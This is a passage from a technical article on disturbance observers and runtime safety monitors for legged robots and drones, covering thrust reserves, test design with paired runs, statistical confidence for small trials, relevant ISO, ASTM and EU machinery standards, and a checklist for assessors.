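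For the first 15,000 training iterations, the policy learned to walk without outside forces but already received the observer's output. For another 20,000 iterations, forces of up to 40 N acted on the robot's torso and hands. The baseline had the same training but did not receive the estimate.

In simulation, a constant force of up to 60 N acted on the torso for ten seconds while the robot walked. ADAPT kept closer to the commanded speed and drifted less, especially under the stronger forces. On the real robot, a weight of 1, 2 or 4 kg hung from one hand. The baseline sagged towards the weight, while ADAPT leaned away from it and walked straighter. Lyu, Jia and colleagues plot these gains but give no overall percentages. The hardware comparison had three trials per policy for each combination of weight and speed.

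A slow observer is suited to constant forces. ADAPT's observer has a gain of 3 per second, which gives a lag of 0.33 seconds, and the low-pass filter after it adds about 0.23 seconds. The total of 0.56 seconds is longer than the 0.4 seconds allowed for detecting a humanoid's fall. Lyu, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate lags behind sudden pushes and foot impacts.

PACE, PhyFilter and ADAPT come from overlapping groups, and Jindou Jia co-wrote all three. Tests by other laboratories would strengthen the evidence.

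### When compensation fails

An observer corrects only the slow part of a disturbance. With a gain of 1 per second, the estimate reaches 38 percent of a steady push after 0.48 seconds, which is how long the 80 N push in the PACE test lasted. The estimate doesn't drop to zero as soon as the push ends, so the motors briefly compensate for a force that is no longer there. Han and colleagues attribute the fast recovery to the policy and the compensation together, not to the observer's speed alone.

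Repeated forces are worse. For a force that swings back and forth $f$ times a second, the share left after an ideal torque correction is

$$\frac{2\pi f}{\sqrt{(2\pi f)^2 + L^2}}.$$

For a disturbance force that oscillates once per second, a gain of 1 leaves 99 percent of the force uncancelled, while a gain of 50, as in De Luca's collision experiments, leaves 12 percent.

A high gain also amplifies sensor errors, which appear in the observer's output as forces. ADAPT calculates momentum partly from a body velocity derived from laser scans. If a scanning error makes that velocity jump by 0.1 m/s, a 35 kg robot with a gain of 3 appears to receive a push of $3 \times 35 \times 0.1 = 10.5$ N. With a gain of 50, the false push would be 175 N.

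The disturbance can also be larger than any the policy was trained on. The torque formula still works for a large load, but the robot may crouch or stumble into states that were not in the training data. If the policy receives the estimate as an input, that input will also be outside the range used in training. ADAPT handled 60 N after training at 40 N. PACE carried nearly four times its heaviest training load but failed beyond 11.5 kg.

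Finally, the motors can reach their limits and deliver less force than commanded. An observer that uses the commanded force then counts the shortfall as a further disturbance. Suppose that a drone needs 9.8 N to hover and can produce 19.6 N. If a downdraught pushes it down with 11 N, it is 1.2 N short. With a gain of 1, the estimate grows by 1.2 N every second while the downdraught lasts. If the air calms after ten seconds, the drone stays at full thrust for another 1.2 seconds while the estimate falls. Engineers prevent this by giving the observer the delivered force and capping the correction.

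Sometimes the robot should not resist a disturbance. If an arm presses against a person, the observer's disturbance estimate includes the contact force, and compensating for it makes the arm press harder. *SAC-Loco* (2025) describes a quadruped that normally yields to outside forces by an adjustable amount and switches to a separate safe policy when it detects a potential failure.

### How much authority a drone has left

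A 1 kg drone that can produce 19.6 N of thrust uses half of it, 9.8 N, to hover. Its maximum thrust is twice its weight, which is a realistic ratio. *Dynamics-Invariant Quadrotor Control using Scale-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Vaidya and Keshavan, 2025) trained a policy for drones with ratios of 2 to 2.75 and flew it on one with a ratio of 1.9.

A steady downward pull of 5 N, perhaps from a snagged cable, raises the thrust needed for hovering to 14.8 N. The reserve is

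$$R = 19.6 - 9.8 - 5 = 4.8 \text{ N},$$

about half of the former 9.8 N. With perfect compensation, the drone hovers exactly as before, but it responds differently when it has to move.

| | No load | 5 N load |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest upward acceleration | 9.8 m/s² | 4.8 m/s² |
| Distance to stop a descent at 3 m/s | 0.46 m | 0.94 m |
| Greatest tilt without losing height | 60° | 41° |

The drone also drops while the observer's estimate catches up. If nothing else corrects the motion, a 5 N pull and an observer lag of $T$ seconds leave the drone falling at $5T$ m/s. That is 0.25 m/s for a lag of 0.05 seconds and 5 m/s for a lag of one second.

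The reserve also depends on the cause of the disturbance. If the propellers deliver only 75 percent of the commanded thrust, the drone has to command 13.1 N to hover, and the observer estimates a downward force of 3.3 N. If that were an outside force, the reserve would be 6.5 N. But the weakened propellers can produce at most 14.7 N, so the true reserve is 4.9 N. A short test at a different thrust can distinguish the two cases, just as changing the force distinguishes the wheeled robot's load from a dragging brake.

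### Choosing between compensation and restriction

The task determines how much reserve is enough. Suppose that the drone must always be able to stop its descent within $D = 1$ m. For a drone of mass $m$, the highest safe descent speed is

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{2RD}{m}}.$$

At the usual speed of 3 m/s, the drone needs a reserve of 4.5 N. The 5 N pull leaves 4.8 N, so the drone can compensate and keep its usual speed with only 0.3 N to spare. A pull of 6.8 N leaves 3 N, so the speed limit has to fall to 2.4 m/s.

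The monitor should also check whether the estimated force accounts for the robot's motion. It adds the force to its model, predicts the next state again and measures the remaining error, the unexplained residual. When a steady 5 N pull begins, an observer with a lag of 0.2 seconds leaves 0.25 N unexplained after 0.6 seconds. If much more remains after one second, the disturbance may be changing too fast, a sensor may be faulty or the model may be wrong in some other way.

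| What the monitor finds | Response |
|---|---|
| Reserve of at least 4.5 N, and the estimate explains the motion | Compensate at normal speed |
| Reserve between 2 and 4.5 N, and the estimate explains the motion | Compensate, and lower the speed limit with the formula |
| Reserve below 2 N, or more than 0.5 N unexplained for a second | Hand over to a backup controller, or land |

The 2 N and 0.5 N limits are placeholders. A team would set the first from the gusts the drone must withstand and the second from nominal flights with compensation on. The formula also leaves out reaction time, which needs a separate allowance.

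If a residual is unexplained, the program should stop increasing the correction, because the source of the error is no longer known. The backup controller must not depend on the suspect sensor. A drone should start landing while it still has spare thrust, which it needs to slow its descent.

Each joint of a legged robot has its own torque reserve, and the smallest reserve limits how large a disturbance the robot can compensate for. ADAPT's scaled estimates are a convenient starting point, but they cover only the disturbance. The monitor also has to subtract the peak torque that each joint needs during a normal step.

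### Watching the effort as well as the error

A compensated fault can grow for a long time with little effect on the robot's path. Suppose ice forms on the 1 kg drone and adds 0.5 N of load every minute (ignoring the small change in mass). Until the motors reach their limit, an observer with a lag of one second leaves at most 0.5/60, or about 0.008 N, of the load uncompensated, so the height error stays close to zero.

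The reserve meanwhile falls below 4.5 N after 10.6 minutes and below 2 N after 15.6 minutes. The drone starts to sink only when the reserve runs out, after 19.6 minutes. A monitor that checks only the height error raises its alarm at that point, when the drone can no longer slow its descent. A monitor that also checks the correction would have lowered the speed limit nine minutes earlier and started the landing four minutes earlier.

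Ordinary feedback hides faults from detectors in the same way, but an observer also produces an estimate of how much the system is correcting. The monitor should record that estimate, its rate of change and the unexplained residual. A CUSUM on the estimate would detect slow growth long before it reached the reserve limit, and a comparison with earlier flights would reveal a correction that is constant but larger than before.

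Sustained effort also uses more energy. For an ideal rotor, power is proportional to thrust^1.5, so hovering against the 5 N pull takes about 86 percent more power and nearly halves the flight time. The drone may have enough thrust to continue its task but too little charge to return, so the monitor should recalculate the remaining range whenever the correction changes.

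## Testing detector and response together

A monitor with a high AUROC does not necessarily make the robot safer, because safety also depends on what the robot does after an alarm and how often alarms interrupt runs that were going well.

In an invented example, a walking robot without a monitor falls in 60 percent of disturbed runs and 0.5 percent of nominal ones. A monitor detects the disturbance in 90 percent of disturbed runs and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of nominal ones. A backup controller takes over after each alarm. After a takeover, the robot falls in 20 percent of disturbed runs and 10 percent of nominal ones, because taking over mid-stride is itself risky.

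| Disturbed runs in every 1,000 | Falls without the monitor | Falls with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 | 21 |
| 5 | 8 | 11 |

The monitor and its AUROC are the same in both rows, but the monitor reduces falls only if more than about 13 in 1,000 runs are disturbed. When disturbances are rarer than that, it makes the robot fall more often. A test that disturbs half the runs would not show this, so a team should report fall rates separately for disturbed and nominal runs, then weight them by how often disturbances occur in service.

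### Four versions of the same test

To find out where a benefit comes from, the team should run the same test on four versions of the system, in this order:

1. **The policy alone.** The monitor records its alarms but can't act on them.
2. **The restriction always on.** The speed limit or backup controller is active from the start of every run.
3. **The full system.** The monitor decides when to restrict the policy.
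4. **An ideal detector.** The test software switches the restriction on at the moment it injects the disturbance, and never in nominal runs.

Suppose the results look like this, again with invented numbers.

| Version | Falls in 200 disturbed runs | Falls in 200 nominal runs | Average time for a nominal run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 80 | 2 | 60 s |
| Restriction always on | 36 | 3 | 90 s |
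| Full system | 56 | 3 | 63 s |
| Ideal detector | 40 | 2 | 60 s |

Comparing the policy alone with the policy under a permanent restriction shows what the restriction does without a detector. Here it prevents 44 falls but makes every nominal run 30 seconds longer. If the restriction made the robot fall more often, as a torque limit can, no detector could make the design work.

The full system is 27 seconds faster than the permanent restriction but has 20 more falls because it restricts the policy only after an alarm. If a permanent restriction adds little time, the robot may not need a monitor.

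The full system has 16 more falls than the ideal detector because of missed and late alarms. Better detection could prevent roughly that many. The other 40 falls happen even when the response starts immediately, so preventing them requires a better response or a better policy. In Haider and colleagues' moving-box test, for example, holding the arm still could not have prevented most of the drops.

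The ideal detector restricts the policy in every disturbed run, including those in which the policy would not have failed. If the restriction carries its own risk, a monitor that predicts failure could outperform the ideal detector.

Ward and colleagues' cave flights included the first three versions but no ideal detector. A useful fifth version raises alarms at random times, but as often as the real monitor. If this version prevents as many falls as the monitor, the timing of the monitor's alarms adds no benefit.

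The policy must have the same weights in every version. If the team retrains it without the restriction, the comparison mixes the effect of training with the effect of intervening at runtime.

Each version should also face the same scenarios. *Escape-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Quadrotor Safety under Body-Rate Limits* (2026) uses a random seed to give every controller the same start, obstacle motion and disturbances. Suppose a team runs 100 scenarios, each once with the monitor and once without. The robot survives both runs in 70 scenarios and falls in both in 12. In 15 scenarios it falls only without the monitor, and in 3 only with it.

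If the monitor made no difference, a split as uneven as 15 to 3 would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time. If the runs were not paired, the same totals (27 falls against 15) would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time. The three runs in which only the monitored robot fell are worth examining closely, because the intervention probably caused those falls.

A team can't replay a run exactly on hardware, so it should test the versions in random order. Otherwise, a warm motor or a low battery might always affect the same version.

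### What to measure

Falls or collisions need to be counted over a fixed run length, because a robot that lasts longer may still fail. In *How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies Change Quadrotor Controller* (2026), a simulated drone with weakened actuators failed after 3.36 seconds. Softening the limit on its tilt extended the flight to 6.44 seconds, which would look like a large improvement in a table of average survival times, but the drone still failed.

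**Time lost** is the extra time the robot needs for the same nominal task, including pauses and any wait for a person to restart it.

**Needless interventions** are alarms in runs that the policy would have survived. The paired run without the monitor gives a good estimate of whether it would have survived, even when a disturbance was present.

**Recovery after an alarm** is the share of alarms after which the robot reaches its specified safe state in time. False alarms can inflate this rate. If a robot recovers after all 50 false alarms that occur while it is standing still, but after only 3 of 10 real disturbances, its overall recovery rate is 88 percent. The team should therefore report the rate for disturbed runs separately. It should also count how often a new alarm follows soon after the restriction ends.

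The test must also include computation time. In the same drone study, four controller variants completed a 20-second run when their commands took effect instantly. But the control period was 20 milliseconds, and the 99th-percentile computation time ranged from 32 to 102 milliseconds across the variants. When the simulation replayed the measured delays, three of the four failed.

### Injecting faults

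In simulation, the test software can change friction, mass, motor strength or sensor delay at any time step. It should introduce these faults while the policy is running and at random points in the gait, since a push just before a foot lands affects the robot differently from one just after.

The simulator should be more detailed than the model inside the monitor or filter, because otherwise the test partly checks the model against itself. *Escape-Aware Control Barrier Functions* computes its safety margin from a simple model but tests that margin on a simulated drone with motor lag and a separate attitude controller.

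On hardware, engineers can strap weights to the robot, lay a slippery sheet on the floor, delay sensor messages or reduce a motor's torque in software. To imitate a weak motor, the software must reduce the torque after the monitor has read the command. Otherwise the monitor predicts the reduced motion, and the residual shows no fault. A sensor delay, however, must be added before either the policy or the monitor reads the data.

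A fan provides a gentle disturbance that is easy to repeat. In *Learning End-to-End Control for Omnidirectional Aerial Motion on Overactuated Tilt-rotor Quadrotors* (2026), a drone had to hold its position in a 2.5 m/s wind from a fan. A slack safety rope can protect a walking robot from damage in a fall, but testers should discard any run in which the rope pulled tight before the fall, since it may have held the robot up or pulled it over.

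The team should choose the size of each disturbance before it sees any detector results. It can run the policy alone and find the levels at which the robot falls in about 10, 50 and 90 percent of runs. This range leaves out disturbances that never cause a fall, where there is nothing to prevent, and those that always do, where the response may be unable to help. The team then records these levels, the alarm thresholds and the number of runs, and afterwards reports the results at every level. If it chose the levels later, it could easily pick one that flatters the detector, because a detector can look much better on stronger disturbances, as PEDM did in the lander study.

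Because the monitor is meant for unforeseen disturbances, somebody outside the team should choose a few that its developers have never tested.

Training the same policy again from a different random start can produce a different gait, with different weaknesses. Ten runs of one policy therefore say less about the method than one run of each of ten policies. Suppose five policies make 40 runs each, and outcomes under the same policy have a correlation of 0.1. The 200 runs then carry about as much information as

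$$\frac{200}{1 + 39 \times 0.1} \approx 41$$

independent ones. Repeated training shows whether the method works reliably. A manufacturer that ships one fixed network also has to test that exact network at length.

### How little small trials prove

Suppose a monitor detects the disturbance in 56 of 63 runs, or 89 percent. The Wilson interval gives a range of true detection rates that fit this result. For an observed share $\hat p$ in $n$ independent runs, it is

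$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95 percent confidence. Here the range is 78.8 to 94.5 percent, so the monitor may miss one disturbance in 18 or more than one in five.

If the same monitor raises one false alarm in 15 nominal runs, the interval for its false-alarm rate is 1.2 to 29.8 percent. It could therefore be nearly usable, or it could interrupt almost a third of nominal runs.

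Showing that a detector rarely raises false alarms takes many runs, even if none of them has a false alarm. If the true rate of false alarms is $r$ per run, the chance of $n$ runs without one is $(1-r)^n$. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below $r$, this chance must be at most 5 percent.

| Rate to rule out, per run | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
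| 0.5% | 598 |

Showing with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of runs trigger a false alarm takes 299 runs if none do, or 473 if one does and the team planned in advance to allow it. RAPT had three nominal hardware trials, and three runs without a false alarm rule out only rates above 63 percent.

To demonstrate that a robot meets an hourly limit, the team needs to run it without an event for about three divided by the limit, in hours. The imaginary box-carrying humanoid may raise 0.1 false alarms an hour while walking, so the team needs about 30 hours of walking without an alarm. The limit on stairs is 0.01 an hour, which requires about 300 hours.

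Small trials can reveal large effects. In Lin and colleagues' tests on an oily floor, their filter raised one controller's successes from 1 in 10 to 8 in 10. Chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 0.5 percent of the time. On the normal floor, another controller improved from 5 in 10 to 9 in 10, a difference that chance alone would produce about 14 percent of the time. A team needs about 150 unpaired runs of each version to reliably detect a drop in the fall rate from 40 to 25 percent.

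Doing that many runs is easy in simulation but difficult on hardware. It makes sense to measure the rates in simulation and use the hardware runs to check the simulator's predictions. If the simulator predicts falls in 10 percent of runs and the real robot falls in 6 of 10, the simulated rates are not credible.

### A trigger that never fired

Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, trained policies that choose both a command and how long to hold it. A safety layer predicts the next state and switches to a conventional backup controller if that state is unsafe. In one test, a simulated 1 kg drone had to hover. The backup took over if the predicted tilt exceeded about 10 degrees or the drone was 2 m or more from its target along any axis.

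They then disturbed the drone's thrust with a constant force of up to 1 N, an oscillating force of up to 1.5 N, or random kicks of up to 2 N. The backup never took over in 100 runs of each condition. Haroon and colleagues interpret this as robustness and say the policy shows "complete insensitivity" to these disturbances. But they also give a simpler explanation. The trigger is based on tilt, while thrust disturbances change the altitude.

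The policy clearly resisted the disturbance to some extent, since an unopposed force of 1 N would have moved the drone 2 m in 2 seconds and set off the position limit. But an altitude error of 1.9 m would not have triggered anything, and Haroon and colleagues don't report altitude errors for the disturbed runs. Even without a disturbance, their figures imply a typical altitude error of about 0.64 m over a 50-second run, compared with about 2 cm when the backup flew the drone throughout. The test therefore shows that the drone stayed level and within 2 m of its target, but not that the policy held its altitude well or that the trigger would catch a failing propeller before the drone hit the ground.

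The same kind of trigger responded strongly when the disturbance acted on the quantity it monitored. On a simulated pendulum, a constant torque of 0.2 N·m raised the share of steps with an override from 0.04 percent to 26 percent, and 0.5 N·m raised it to 89 percent.

If the trigger never fires, the response also goes untested. Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that the backup's stability guarantee does not hold at the drone's shortest control interval. At that interval, a deviation in the linear model can grow by 19 percent per step. The backup kept the drone in the air when it flew throughout, but a measure of the roll rate was 38 times higher than under the policy. To test the handover from the policy to the backup, a team would have to force alarms during flight.

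Similarly, the comparison without the safety layer doesn't measure the layer's effect at runtime. A policy trained without the layer had about twice as much roll as the one trained with it. But the layer never intervened in the full system's runs, so switching it off during those runs would have changed nothing. The lower roll must have come from training with the layer or from chance differences between the two training runs.

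Haroon and colleagues also tested robustness on only one trained copy of each policy. In another experiment, three copies of the pendulum policy at one setting had an average override rate of 16 percent with a standard deviation of 25 points, which is consistent with two copies near 1 percent and one near 45 percent. The copies varied much less when the researchers kept the best version of each from training, as they did for the robustness tests.

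A monitored quantity can also be misleading if it combines too much into one number. *Tilt as a Certified Resource* (2026) describes a drone with tilting rotors and a score for how quickly its motors can change the forces on it. The score measures a volume, which can be large even if the drone can hardly respond in one direction. In 40 sampled states, the response in the weakest direction was typically about eleven times larger when the score was above its limit than when it was below. Above the limit, though, the score and the weakest response were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.04). A score below the limit can therefore serve as an alarm, but a high score doesn't mean the drone can resist a gust from every side.

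For each disturbance on its list, a team should therefore write down which quantity changes first and which signal measures it. The team should then inject the disturbance and check that the monitor's score changes, even if the score stays below the threshold.

### What standards and rules require

ISO 25785-1, the standard that fits walking robots best, is unfinished. According to ISO, it had reached the committee-draft stage by June 2026, up from a working draft a year earlier. It will cover industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It will not apply to flying robots, robots in public places or homes, or robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls.

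According to BSI, the British standards body, the new standard should fill a gap left by two existing ones. ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless industrial trucks, excludes balancing robots, and ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around. The current edition of ISO 10218-1, published in February 2025 (ISO, 2025), covers the safe design of industrial robots and treats the robot as an incomplete machine that somebody else will build into a workplace. A factory arm controlled by a learned policy falls within its scope, but meeting the standard would not show that a humanoid can stop safely in mid-stride.

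ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards in road vehicles that arise when nothing has broken but the intended function can't cope with the situation. Developers following it look for unknown hazardous scenarios as well as known ones. Robot makers face a closely related problem and can borrow the method, though the standard was not written for robots.

For aircraft, ASTM (2021) describes the complete arrangement in F3269-21, which was still in the 2026 edition of its annual book. The arrangement surrounds a complex function that engineers can't certify in the usual way, such as a learned autopilot, with an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function. These surrounding parts must meet the assurance level that a safety assessment sets. The standard also covers safe boundaries, the timing of events and how much the system protects against. An assessor could use the last of these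 topics to question a tilt trigger that doesn't monitor small altitude errors.

F3269-21 is also meant to let developers upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. If that function is a learned policy, they would still have to recalibrate the monitor after each upgrade.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), on machinery, is binding law and applies from 20 January 2027. Until then, the older Machinery Directive remains in force. Several of the new requirements affect runtime monitors:

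- Machines with "self-evolving" behaviour and some autonomy must stay within their defined task and movement space. They must record the decisions of their safety software, and the manufacturer must keep these data for a year.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in ways that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A monitor that raises its own thresholds after an alarm could break this rule.
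- Where autonomous mobile machines need a supervisory function, it must alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations that require intervention. The supervisor must be able to stop the machine or move it to a safe state.
- An emergency stop must not create additional risks, and a power failure must not lead to a hazardous situation. Both are difficult for a robot that falls without power.
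- Where applicable, users must be able to test the safety functions, and the manufacturer has to supply any special equipment they need.

According to the European Parliament's summary, *Regulation on machinery products*, an independent body has to assess any safety function that relies on machine learning with self-evolving behaviour. The regulation's list of definitions does not include "self-evolving", so a manufacturer could argue that a network with fixed weights is exempt. An assessor should settle whether the exemption applies before testing starts.

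*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery to a different part of the AI Act, so most AI requirements for machines will come through the machinery rules rather than directly from the Act. The European Commission must add them by 2 August 2028. The amendment also clarifies that an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A monitor that triggers a safe stop would normally have a safety function, but one that only improves performance would not.

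None of these requirements specifies a detection rate, maximum delay or number of test runs for a disturbance monitor. The manufacturer has to justify those numbers in its own risk assessment.

### A checklist for assessors

| Ask for | Send it back if |
|---|---|
| A specification with disturbances, deadlines, false-alarm limits and a safe state for each phase of the task | The only safe state is "power off" and the robot can fall |
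| The signal that should reveal each disturbance | No signal measures what the disturbance changes first |
| Dated records of severities, thresholds and planned run numbers | The team chose them after seeing the detector's results |
| Results for the policy alone, the permanent restriction, the full system and an ideal detector | The policy's weights differ between versions |
| Falls or collisions over a fixed time, separately for disturbed and nominal runs | The report gives only AUROC or average survival time |
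| Needless interventions per hour, and time lost | The rates are per step or per run, with no conversion |
| Forced alarms in every phase, including mid-stride | The response never ran because the monitor never fired |
| Tests of the backup alone under each disturbance | The tests cover only the backup's normal operation |
| Runs on the robot's own computer, with real delays | The simulation applies every command instantly |
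| Raw counts with 95 percent intervals | A claim of "no false alarms" rests on a few runs |
| Tests on several trained policies, and long tests of the exact network in service | All the evidence comes from one copy, or from an older version |
| At least one disturbance that the developers did not choose | Every test disturbance also helped to tune the monitor |
| Logs of alarms, interventions and threshold changes | The monitor can recalibrate itself after an alarm |
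| A list of changes that require a new test | Retraining, repairs or a new payload are missing from it |
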